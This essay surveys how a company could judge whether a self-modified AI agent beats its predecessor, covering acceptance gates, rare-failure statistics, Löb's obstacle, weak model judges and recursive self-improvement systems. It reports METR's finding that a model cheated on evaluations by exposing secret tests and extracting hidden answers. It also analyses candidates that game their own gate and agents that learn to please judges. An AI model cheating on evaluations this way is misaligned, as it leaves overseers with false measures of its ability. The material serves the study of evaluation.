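A company frustrated by rejections may lower its standard and accept any successor that isn't noticeably worse. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examined this standard after the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting manufacturers update medical software under a protocol agreed in advance, without a new review each time. In the paper's framework, an update is acceptable if it improves at least one measure and worsens no other by more than a small margin.

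Small permitted losses can add up. One of their examples is a product that looks for blocked vessels in brain scans. It catches 87% of the blockages (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 89% of the other scans (its specificity). If the margin is 1 point, an update could lower sensitivity by a point and raise specificity by a tenth of a point, and the next update could do the reverse. Every update would be acceptable, yet after twenty updates sensitivity would be down to 78% and specificity to 80%.

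Drug researchers call this decline "bio-creep". In simulations by Feng and colleagues, it occurred regularly under simple policies that tested each update at a fixed error rate, and much less often under policies that controlled errors across the whole sequence. The stricter policies still approved most of the useful updates. Comparing each candidate with the original version as well as the current one adds further protection, because it limits the total permitted loss to one margin.

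The same weakness could affect newer gates for AI agents. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on Wu and colleagues' error budget but accepts a change if the lower limit on its estimated gain is above a small negative tolerance. Unless the tolerance is zero, a long series of slightly harmful changes could pass.

Accepting B can change the tasks that arrive afterwards, which the basic paired test ignores. Sengupta's design tries to account for this by lowering the estimated gain by an amount meant to cover the shift. The correction requires a known limit on how strongly the agent affects its own tasks, and Sengupta leaves open whether the error guarantee holds once the agent generates its own candidates and alters its own data. The reported coding experiments don't settle this, because Sengupta left this gate out of the live runs to save time.

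Tasks can also change for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a hospital taking on a new group of patients. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the earlier methods for preventing bio-creep control errors only if all the data come independently from one unchanging distribution. For our company, this means a certificate that B earned on last year's bugs may not apply to this year's.

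### Reusing the same tests

New tasks take a lot of work to create, so developers often use one validation set to judge many versions. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when a learner that keeps modifying itself can still rely on a limited amount of data. Their answer depends on capacity, which they measure by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. For a family of yes-or-no classifiers, this is the size of the largest set of examples that the classifiers in the family can label in every possible way.

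One of their examples is a learner that classifies points on a line by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree $d$ can match any labelling of $d + 1$ points. If the learner raises the degree whenever this improves its score on the examples it has, it can eventually fit all of them, even if their labels are pure noise, and still do no better than chance on the next one.

Wang and colleagues prove that a learning guarantee that holds for every possible data distribution survives self-modification if and only if all the predictors the learner could turn into, taken together, form a family of bounded capacity. Limiting each version separately isn't enough, because the union of many small families can be very large. They propose accepting a new version only if it beats the old one on validation data by a set margin and belongs to a family of limited capacity that the developers fixed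 before looking at that data. Developers can then safely reuse the validation set, because the statistical bound covers every member of the family at once.

B can still be complex. If the company freezes B and tests it on fresh bugs, Hoeffding's inequality applies whatever B's capacity is. The theorem matters for the process that produces B, and for gates that can't get fresh tasks. It is also a worst-case result, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often do much better than such bounds predict. It is also unclear how to calculate a useful cap for an agent that writes code and chooses its own tools. They treat this as an open problem, and add that the guarantee fails if the agent can loosen the gate's rules.

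The company may also want to know whether B is close to the best agent of its type, to decide whether to keep looking. This is harder than comparing B with A, because the best agent isn't available to run. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser et al., 2021) studies a version of this problem in which a verifier with a small amount of data questions a more powerful prover that it doesn't trust. Even in this simple statistical setting, whether checking takes much less data than learning depends on the family of predictors. For some families, the verifier can confirm that a proposed predictor is nearly the best in the family with far fewer examples than it would need to learn one, but for at least one other family it needs almost as many.

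### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

B could pass the paired test and still wipe the customer database once in ten thousand bugs. A trial of 9,600 bugs, enough by the Hoeffding bound to detect a 5-point gain, has a 38% chance of containing no such incident.

We can work out what a clean record does establish. If B fails with probability $p$ on each task, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tasks is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ for which a clean record would still have at least a 5% chance satisfies

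$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After n clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 clean tests the bound is 0.03%, which still allows about 300 failures in a million uses. An engineer would need about three million clean tests to lower the bound to one in a million, and her verifier would have to recognise the failure if it occurred.

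In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to learn more from a small test by estimating how likely each prompt is to produce a dangerous answer, even if none has appeared. A language model's output is partly random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once might get a dangerous one on another attempt. They take the ten riskiest prompts in the test, measure how quickly the risk rises towards the extreme end, and extend that trend to the riskiest prompt expected among many more. The extension relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to study record floods and similar events.

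To test the method, they forecast the most dangerous prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 attempts to extract instructions for making hazardous substances, using only 100 to 1,000 test prompts. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. About a third were too low, the more dangerous error, but forecasts from a simpler method that fits a curve to all the test prompts were too low 72% of the time.

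This improves on counting failures because it can raise an alarm before anything has gone wrong. It works best when the bad output is easy to specify. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword, which can be calculated directly from the language model. For B, the engineer would need to estimate the probability of a destructive action that might involve twenty steps and take many different forms, which could require a great many runs per bug.

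The forecasts also assume that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same distribution, and that nobody adapts their attacks to the model's answers. They therefore don't cover a kind of bug that didn't exist during the trial, or an input that someone designed to trigger bad behaviour and kept out of the sample.

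## What can be proved about a successor before it runs

A proof can cover every input at once, including an input designed to trigger bad behaviour that random sampling could miss. For example, we can prove that the sum of any two odd numbers is even without testing individual pairs. If the engineer could prove from B's code that B fixes more bugs than A, she could skip the trial. If a program could settle such questions for her, the company could automate its gate. Such a program exists for circuits, though it may be far too slow, but no program can settle every case for agents that can run indefinitely.

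### A candidate that runs the gate

Moser and colleagues write the gate as $V(p, q)$, which is 1 if the gate approves replacing agent $p$ with agent $q$ and 0 if it rejects the replacement. The gate can read both programs in full and run them, but it must always reach a verdict. They use a very simple true score, where $J(p) = 1$ if $p$, given the input 0, eventually stops and outputs 1, and $J(p) = 0$ otherwise. An agent can therefore fail by outputting something else or by running forever.

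Suppose that some gate is both sound and complete for this score. Let the incumbent A output 0, so that $J(A) = 0$ and a candidate improves on A exactly when it outputs 1. Now somebody submits a candidate Q that works like this:

1. Q runs the gate on its own case, computing $V(A, Q)$.
2. If the gate approves, Q outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, Q outputs 1.

If the gate approves Q, then Q outputs 0 and is no better than A, so the gate isn't sound. If the gate rejects Q, then Q outputs 1 and is better than A, so the gate isn't complete. Since the gate must either approve or reject Q, no gate can be both sound and complete.

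Q can run the gate on itself, even though this seems to require its code to contain a complete copy of itself. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that for any computable function $f$ that turns programs into programs, some program $e$ behaves exactly as $f(e)$ does. Here $f(e)$ is a program that computes $V(A, e)$ and then does the opposite of what the verdict calls for, and Q is a program that behaves as $f(Q)$ does. A quine, which is a program that prints its own source code, is a familiar and harmless example of the same kind of self-reference.

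The proof assumes that the gate always gives an answer. If the gate ran forever on Q, it would make no mistake, because Q would wait forever for the verdict, output nothing and be no improvement. But a company still waiting for a verdict can't tell whether its gate is about to approve or will never finish.

The argument also works for any other score that depends only on an agent's behaviour, not on how its code is written, as long as some possible agent scores higher than A. If the score were the share of bugs fixed, for example, Q would copy A's behaviour when the gate approved Q, and the behaviour of an agent that fixes more bugs when the gate rejected Q.

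### What the theorem adds to Rice's

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. For a fixed agent A, "better than A" is a behavioural property that some programs have and others lack, so the theorem applies to it. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem about gates is close to a restatement of Rice's, and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits a 2012 work by Wiedermann with applying Rice's theorem to self-improvement.

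Moser and colleagues also test some natural ways around the problem. For example, a company doesn't need a verdict on every candidate. It might be content with a search procedure that reads the code of whatever generates the candidates and returns one improvement if there is one. Such a search can still fail, even though it can skip any candidate it can't assess. Suppose the generator lists a single new candidate, followed only by copies of A. The new candidate runs the search on this same list, outputs 0 if the search picks it and outputs 1 otherwise. If the search picks it, the candidate outputs 0 and is not an improvement. If the search doesn't pick it, the candidate outputs 1 and is an improvement, but the search has returned a copy of A or nothing.

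Letting the gate flip coins doesn't help either, even if it may give the wrong verdict up to a third of the time on any pair of agents. Every run of such a gate ends, so there are only finitely many sequences of coin flips. An ordinary program could try them all and return the more common verdict. That program would be a sound and complete gate without randomness, which is impossible.

Keeping the gate's code secret would make it harder for an outsider to write Q, but Q would still exist, so the gate couldn't be both sound and complete. Secrecy also tends to weaken over time, because each acceptance or rejection gives the people or agents who propose candidates some information about how the gate decides.

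### Time limits restore the guarantee for a smaller claim

The impossibility no longer applies if the company limits how long it watches each program run. Let $J_T(p)$ be 1 if $p$ outputs 1 within $T$ steps, and 0 otherwise. The gate runs A for $T$ steps, then does the same with each candidate on a finite list, and returns the first one that scores higher than A. If the generator takes too long to produce a candidate, the gate skips it. This procedure always finishes, returns only candidates with a higher $J_T$ than A, and finds one whenever the generator produces one in time. The limits can vary from case to case, as long as the gate can calculate them in advance.

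Q is now harmless because it runs out of time and scores 0. To work out the verdict on itself, it would have to run the whole search, which takes more than $T$ steps because it includes simulating candidates for up to $T$ steps each.

Moser and colleagues extend the result to agents that act over many steps, such as one that edits a file, runs the tests and edits again. If the number of steps is limited, the possible actions and observations are finite, and the probabilities of the environment's responses are known, the gate can calculate the expected score exactly by summing over every possible history. But if the environment can respond in ten ways at each of twenty steps, there may be $10^{20}$ histories. A company could rarely do this calculation and would usually go back to sampling.

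Practice already looks a little like this, since most benchmarks have a timeout and most companies consider only a few candidates. The trouble is that the guarantee covers only the bounded score. Suppose the company has ten benchmark bugs and allows ten minutes for each. The incumbent fixes all ten but takes eleven minutes every time, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update speeds up the work on one bug and breaks the work on another:

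| | Fixed in time | Fixed too late | Not fixed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| After update 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| After update 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate's measurements are accurate each time, and nobody is trying to game them. The "bio-creep" in medical software came from policies that tolerated small losses, but here the agent gets worse even though the gate requires a strict gain at every step.

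With a longer timeout of twelve minutes per bug, the first update would have lowered the score from 10 to 9, exposing the problem immediately. Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the short limit for routine rounds and occasionally re-evaluating with a longer one, but they don't know how fast scores could drift if whoever proposes the updates adapted to that schedule.

The damage in this example is also limited, because a timeout can only make an agent look worse than it is. The true score can't fall below the measured one, so requiring a measured score of nine out of ten would protect the company from this kind of drift. It wouldn't protect against tests that wrongly pass bad patches, because those can raise the measured score above the true one.

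### How much the theorem should worry a company

Theorems of this kind concern the worst case. They rule out a gate that judges every possible program correctly, but the company only has to judge the candidates it receives. They also rule out only a gate that is both sound and complete, so a sound gate is still possible if the company is willing to reject some good successors.

Moser and colleagues describe Q as the formal counterpart of an agent that games its evaluator. The comparison is a bit loose. An agent that has learned to game a benchmark does well on the benchmark and badly elsewhere, whereas Q does well only if the gate rejects it. It's hard to see why anyone would train an agent like Q. Its existence shows that a perfect automatic gate is impossible, but it isn't evidence of how often an imperfect one will make mistakes.

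They also point out that their theorems don't constrain a gate that consults a human, because such a gate isn't a computable procedure. This is only mildly reassuring, because the theorems give no reason to think a human would decide well, and a candidate that could predict the engineer's verdict reliably enough could do to her what Q does to the gate.

### Accepting only changes that come with a proof

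One way to build a sound gate is to accept B only if it comes with a proof that it is better than A. The gate then only has to check the proof, which is easy because each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule.

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite its own code. The program starts with ordinary problem-solving code, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, its environment and the reward it should maximise. The searcher looks for new code and a proof that switching to it now would yield more expected reward than keeping the current code. When it finds both, the machine switches to the new code, which can replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

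Before a Gödel machine changes itself, it must prove that the change is better than leaving everything as it is, which includes continuing to search. If waiting for a larger improvement would be better, that proof doesn't exist, so the machine can't accept the smaller one. Schmidhuber concludes that any change the machine makes is the best available, relative to its axioms and resources.

The drawback is that the machine has to ignore improvements it can't prove. Moser and colleagues show that, for their simple score, any such gate misses infinitely many. A program could list every pair of agents that the gate would ever accept by working through all possible proofs in order of length. But no program can list every pair in which $q$ really is better than $p$, because sometimes $p$ is worse only because it never finishes, and no finite amount of watching can confirm that. The gate's list must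 therefore lack infinitely many pairs, since if it lacked only finitely many, a programmer could complete it by adding them by hand. When A never finishes, the gate may reject a better B because it can't prove that A is bad.

Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this. If a change has no proof of its usefulness, he says, humans can't do much about it either. But humans often accept changes without proof. The engineer who runs B on thousands of random bugs can have good evidence that B is better without being able to prove anything about its code.

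Some successors to the Gödel machine no longer rely on proof. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, discusses coding agents that edit their own code and use benchmark performance to decide which versions to develop further. It reports a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further self-improvement, so choosing versions by their scores can mislead.

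### Why an agent can't vouch for its successor's proofs

Suppose A has to decide for itself whether to hand over to B. *New report* (2015), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces a paper on this problem by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. They start from what they call the Vingean principle: if A could predict everything a smarter successor would do, A would already be as smart as the successor. So A has to reason about B in general terms. The natural argument is that B will act only when it has proved the action safe, and whatever B proves is true, so whatever B does will be safe.

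In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described what goes wrong with this argument when A and B use the same proof system. Call the system $L$, and write $\Box\varphi$ for "$L$ proves $\varphi$". For each action B might take, A needs to prove

$$\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the claim that the action is safe. But Löb's theorem, from 1955, implies that if $L$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, then $L$ also proves $\varphi$ itself. If A could prove in general that B's safety proofs are right, it could therefore prove that every action is safe, including wiping the customer database.

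The proof of Löb's theorem uses self-reference, much as Q does. Take a sentence $\psi$ that is equivalent to "if $L$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$". Then:

1. If $L$ proves $\psi$, it can also prove that it has done so, and from these two facts it can prove $\varphi$. $L$ can carry out this reasoning too, so it proves $\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box\varphi$.
2. By assumption $L$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$. Together these give $\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi$.
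3. That is equivalent to $\psi$, so $L$ has proved $\psi$. It can therefore prove $\Box\psi$, and from that $\varphi$.

A can still check any particular proof that B shows it, but it can't certify beforehand that all of B's proofs will be right. Checking them one by one doesn't help if B replaces A, because A won't be there to do it.

The same obstacle affects an agent's trust in its own past work. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a MIRI workshop, describes an agent that proves a difficult theorem and writes it in a notebook. A week later, the agent reads the note and can infer that it once proved the theorem, but it can't conclude that the theorem is true without proving it again. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences, and proposes two weaker logics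 that avoid the problem.

An agent could trust a successor that used a weaker proof system, because a strong system can often prove that a weaker one is sound. But each successor in such a chain would reason in a weaker system than the last, when the aim is to build more capable successors. Herreshoff's "waterfall" construction allows an endless chain of trust, but it also allows endless procrastination. An agent whose goal is that somebody eventually presses a button can prove that its successor will make sure this happens, so it leaves the job to the successor. The successor reasons in the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. *Vingean Reflection* lists two methods that avoid this problem, a modified waterfall and model polymorphism, but an agent using model polymorphism trusts an exact copy of itself on only some of its goals.

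Another approach is to add assumptions. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented the rule "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$" in a working theorem prover by assuming that a large cardinal exists, which is an infinite number so large that the usual axioms of set theory can't prove it exists. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that nothing like this is necessary, because an agent that uses a logic must already believe that the logic is consistent, and can extend this belief to other agents' proofs. A reader replied that this only creates a new system, $L'$, in which one can trust $L$ but not $L'$ itself. The reply seems logically right, but the paper's argument may still be good enough for the engineer. She already relies on ordinary mathematics without a proof that it is consistent, and would take no greater risk by relying on B's proofs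 in the same mathematics.

The obstacle may matter less for agents that reason with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to modify itself. In their simplest result, the agent chooses its whole policy in one calculation, so it never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't foresee. A more realistic version assumes that the agent doesn't get stuck in bad coordination with itself, which they admit comes close to assuming that its own decisions are good.

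MIRI concedes that real agents probably won't base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. Löb's theorem therefore limits what A can prove about B, but leaves open how confident A could be in B on weaker grounds.

### Why it works for compilers

People have proved something close to the perfect-record claim for one kind of program, the compiler. A compiler translates programs from one language into another, usually from the language a programmer writes into the instructions a processor runs. In the terms used here, it is an agent. The makers of a verified compiler have written a machine-checked proof that every translation it produces behaves as the original program does. The proof covers infinitely many programs, including ones that nobody has written yet.

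A verified compiler is consistent with Rice's theorem, which rules out a method that works for every program. Its makers needed a proof for only one program, and they could design that program to be provable.

A compiler written in its own input language can also translate itself. If its correctness proof covers every program in that language, the proof covers this translation too. The translated compiler is then correct because it behaves as the original does, and by induction so is every compiler produced by repeating the process. If the makers write a better version with its own proof, the old compiler can translate that correctly too. CakeML, a verified compiler, compiles itself. CompCert, another verified compiler, can't, because it translates C but is written in a different language.

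Löb's theorem is not an obstacle, because a separate, fixed proof checker does all the checking, and no compiler in the chain has to prove that the next one's reasoning is sound. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, applies this arrangement to programs that modify themselves while running. A language model or anyone else may propose a change, but the proposal must include a proof, and only the small program that checks the proof needs to be trustworthy. In Amin's main example, that program is part of Lean, the proof language in which Moser and colleagues also wrote their three main theorems.

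The program in that example is an interpreter, which runs other programs directly. One accepted change gives a meaning to expressions that apply one number to others, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no proof can show that it preserves existing results. The rule is precise and useful, but it would also accept a pointless addition, because it doesn't require a change to be an improvement.

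### What would the specification say?

Even a precise specification can leave out something important. A compiler shared by many customers might translate every program correctly and still leak one customer's code to another, through its choice among equally correct translations or through the time it takes to respond. Engineers can prohibit such leaks in the specification once somebody has thought of them.

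To prove that B is a better bug-fixer, the company would first have to write down what "better" means. It could require a proof that B fixes every bug A fixes, and at least one more. The compiler's specification works because both programming languages have exact definitions, but a report that the billing program crashes on 29 February doesn't come with an exact definition of what the program should do. Much of that may be known only to the people who use it. The requirement is also too strict, because it would exclude a B that fixed twelve more bugs in every hundred but missed one that A could fix.

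The company could instead ask for a proof that B fixes a larger share of bugs. That proof would require a specification of the task distribution $D$, which nobody can supply if $D$ is open. The Gödel machine has the same difficulty because its axioms must describe its environment and what counts as reward. If those axioms are wrong, a valid proof can still lead to a change that makes things worse.

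It is easier to specify things that B must never do. For example, the engineer might be able to prove that the code around B prevents it from reaching the customer database, whatever commands it issues. She could do this without analysing the trained model, so the proof would still hold if another agent replaced B. However, it would not show whether B can fix bugs.

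## Tasks that were never tested or that nobody can score

A task can be "unseen" in three senses. It could be a new draw from a known distribution, such as another display bug like the hundreds in B's trial. It could be a new kind of task, such as a bug in a payment system that the company hasn't bought yet. Or it could be a task that B can attempt today but whose output the engineer can't score. If she asks B to redesign the billing program so that it stays cheap to maintain for ten years, she may have a design within an hour but not know for a decade whether it is good.

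Random sampling only deals with new draws, because it relies on next year's bugs having the same distribution as the bugs in the trial. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of next year's bugs that belong to kinds missing from the trial. B's overall advantage over A is then

$$\mu = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mu_{\text{old}} + \varepsilon\,\mu_{\text{new}}$$

The engineer can measure $\mu_{\text{old}}$, B's advantage on the kinds of bug she tested, as precisely as her resources allow. Her trial contains no direct evidence about $\mu_{\text{new}}$, B's advantage on new kinds, which could be anything from −1 to 1. If $\mu_{\text{old}}$ is 5 points, B is certain to be better overall only if $\varepsilon$ is below 4.8%. This threshold allows for the worst case, in which A fixes every new kind of bug and B fixes none. If B were 20 points worse than A on the new kinds, the company would still gain by switching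 as long as those kinds made up less than a fifth of the work.

Skill usually carries over, so an agent that is better at the old bugs will probably be better at the new ones. The engineer can partly check this by trying B on several kinds of task that its developers never used. But her sample size here is the number of kinds of task, so a thousand bugs from one unfamiliar program are closer to one observation than to a thousand.

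More testing doesn't help with outputs that she can't score. She could collect a thousand ten-year designs from B and still have no values of $v$ to add up.

### Where the measurements run out

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had trouble with both the range and the scoring of its tasks. It summarises a model's ability by its 50% time horizon. This is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the tasks come from software engineering because success is clear and agents can check their own work. A January 2026 update raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and METR's data file still used the updated suite in early October.

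Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer. If an agent completes three of those five, a 95% confidence interval for its success rate on such tasks runs from about 15% to 95%, even treating the five as a random sample of all long tasks. Adding more long tasks is slow because somebody has to write each one and estimate how long a person would need.

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on this suite and found that the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests, and in another, Sol extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

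Counting these attempts as failures, as METR usually does, gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to over 270 hours. Discarding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

The estimates differ so much partly because counting cheating as failure measures how often Sol does the task it was given, while counting it as success measures how often Sol gets a passing score. Discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

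METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.) The conclusion may well be right, but a trend in earlier models is weak evidence about any one new model, and it would be especially misleading about a successor that departed from the trend.

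### When the judge is weaker than the agent

When expert scoring is slow or expensive, a company can have a model do most of it. For instance, A could review B's patches while experts score a small sample to find out how biased A's verdicts are. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows how much expert time this can save.

Write $\tilde v$ for the judge's verdict on a patch, which is 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", and $v$ for the truth as before. The basic estimate of B's score is

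$$\hat J(B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde v_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(v_j - \tilde v_j\right)$$

The first average is the judge's score for B on $N$ patches, and $N$ can be very large because the judge is cheap. The second average comes from $n$ other patches that the experts have scored as well, and on average it cancels the judge's bias. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased estimate from the same data is more precise. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, $n$ expert scores are then worth only

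$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

expert scores without a judge, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth.

The paper's main theorem is that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than B is. The judge can therefore at best halve the number of expert scores the company needs.

For example, if B writes 1,000 patches, of which 900 work, and the judge is right about 90% of the good patches and 90% of the bad ones, it rejects 90 of the 100 bad patches but also 90 good ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. B fails so rarely that the judge makes as many errors as there are bad patches. Here $\rho^2$ is 0.39, so the company needs 39% fewer expert scores. If B fixed only half its bugs, the company would need 64% fewer with the same judge.

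The theorem assumes that the experts score a random sample and that the scores are yes-or-no verdicts, though a similar limit holds for a standard method when the judge gives probabilities. It also requires the estimate to be unbiased whatever the judge's faults are, so the company can't assume that the judge is equally biased towards A and B. Equal bias would cancel in the comparison, but assuming it would be risky if B had learned to write the sort of patch that the judge tends to approve.

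The assumption that the judge is no more accurate than B is the easiest to avoid. It fits tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as giving one. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as B, the limit rises from a factor of 2 to 20. In the example above, a judge that is right about 99% of both good and bad patches would reduce the need for expert scores by about 90%. The theorem is therefore compatible with checking being much easier than producing, and it shows how much depends on whether that is true of the task at hand.

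Dorner and colleagues also tested real models as judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the possible saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. The models they tested are now old, but the theorem applies to newer ones as long as its assumptions hold.

For outputs that nobody can score, $n$ is zero, so there is nothing with which to correct the judge. The consequences can be worse than a little extra noise. Imagine that A judges two candidates, B and C, by their answers to 100 questions of the form "is this change safe to release?". A itself would answer 80 correctly. Both candidates are right whenever A is, and B also gets 5 of the other 20 right, while C gets 15 of them. A marks an answer as correct if it matches its own:

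| | Matches A where A is right | Matches A where A is wrong | True score | Score from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| B | 80 | 15 | 85 | 95 |
| C | 80 | 5 | 95 | 85 |

Judge A ranks the candidates in exactly the wrong order, because it marks each improvement on its own answers as a mistake. Dorner and colleagues prove that this always happens when each question has two possible answers and the candidates get right every question the judge gets right. With more possible answers, the ranking is usually less distorted. When Llama 3 70B, which had 79% accuracy on MMLU, judged the ten best models on that test, their order changed a lot but didn't reverse.

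This can happen even when a judge usually agrees with experts. A judge that agrees with them on 85% of an agent's answers can misstate that agent's score by as much as 15 points in either direction. Without further evidence, the company could trust the judge's ranking of two agents only if their true scores differed by more than 30 points, and successive versions of an agent rarely differ by that much.

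### Can B build something better than B?

If the company wants B to build its successor, the test should include this ability, which is probably the hardest to test. We can ask B to build an agent, C, and check whether C is better than B. But if we want improvement to continue, C also has to be good at building a successor, D. How good D is depends partly on how good a successor D can build, and so on, so the test would never end.

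One way to write this down is to let $u(p)$ be the value of agent $p$'s ordinary work, scaled from 0 to 1, and $s(p)$ the successor it would build. If each later generation counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, then

$$J(p) = u(p) + \gamma\,u(s(p)) + \gamma^2 u(s(s(p))) + \dots$$

When $\gamma$ is one half, the engineer can test B and two generations of its descendants and stop there without much worry, because all later generations together contribute at most a quarter of a point out of a possible two. But Good's intelligence explosion would make later generations matter more than earlier ones. If $\gamma$ is 1 or more, the untested part of the sum has no upper limit.

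A natural reply is that abilities correlate. Building a coding agent mostly involves writing code, so an agent that fixes bugs better will probably build better agents too, and those should inherit the advantage. The correlation doesn't need to be perfect, only strong enough that choosing agents by their scores also tends to choose good builders.

Researchers have run several systems on roughly this premise. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that modifies its own code and relies on benchmark results where Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would need a proof. Because the paper treats self-improvement as a coding task, a coding benchmark is a plausible test of it. The system keeps an archive of agents and can branch from an earlier one, so it doesn't depend entirely on the current best agent.

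The system improves less of itself than its name suggests. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that the language models stay frozen, so the system changes only the code around them. It also can't change the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents. According to *Hyperagents* (2026), the instructions for each modification come from a fixed mechanism that people designed for coding benchmarks, which limits the system's ability to improve itself in other fields. The correlation is most believable when the test and the work of building the next agent are both coding, and it needs separate evidence in other fields.

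The Huxley-Gödel Machine paper reports that even within coding, an agent's score can correlate weakly with its descendants' scores. For example, agent X might score 60% and have descendants that score 58%, 55% and 52%, while agent Y scores 50% and has descendants that score 57%, 62% and 66%. Selecting by the parents' scores would keep X and discard Y, the better line.

Their remedy is to judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that the system pools the descendants' results and uses Thompson sampling to decide which agent to extend. The system keeps a probability distribution over each clade's success rate, draws one value at random from each distribution, and extends the clade with the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wide distribution, so it is still sometimes chosen.

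The developers also prove that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true clade scores could simulate a Gödel machine. A real gate doesn't have the true scores, because they depend on descendants that don't exist yet. The method makes sense for a search that can build many descendants with few resources and discard most of them. A company following it would let B build some successors before deciding whether to accept B. The correlation was supposed to make that resource-intensive test unnecessary.

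### AIDE² and its hidden tests

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI ran that expensive test in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026). Their system, AIDE², improves agents that do machine-learning research. Each agent receives a program and a measurable score to raise, then tries edits until it has spent a fixed budget. An outer agent reads the results and rewrites the research agent's own code.

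The research agent sees only a public score while it works. Its grade in the outer loop is the average score of its submitted solutions on private data that it never sees. A rewritten agent replaces the current one if its grade is higher. Every agent has the same budget, so a rewritten agent can't win simply by using more resources.

In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. Seven replaced the current version, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites, respectively. These grades alone could be misleading, because the system kept the highest of many noisy results without requiring a minimum improvement. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that a single falsely accepted rewrite can derail the rest of the search.

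They therefore tested the agents on four benchmarks that hadn't been used in the selection. Three were new tasks from familiar families. The fourth, improving a physics-based weather model, was a new kind of task. The final agent, from step 85, matched or beat the human-engineered one on all four. This is good evidence that the improvement was real and some evidence, from a single benchmark, that it extends to new kinds of task. An earlier agent, from step 47, had a lower grade than the final one but did better on two of the four benchmarks, including the weather model, where the difference was tiny.

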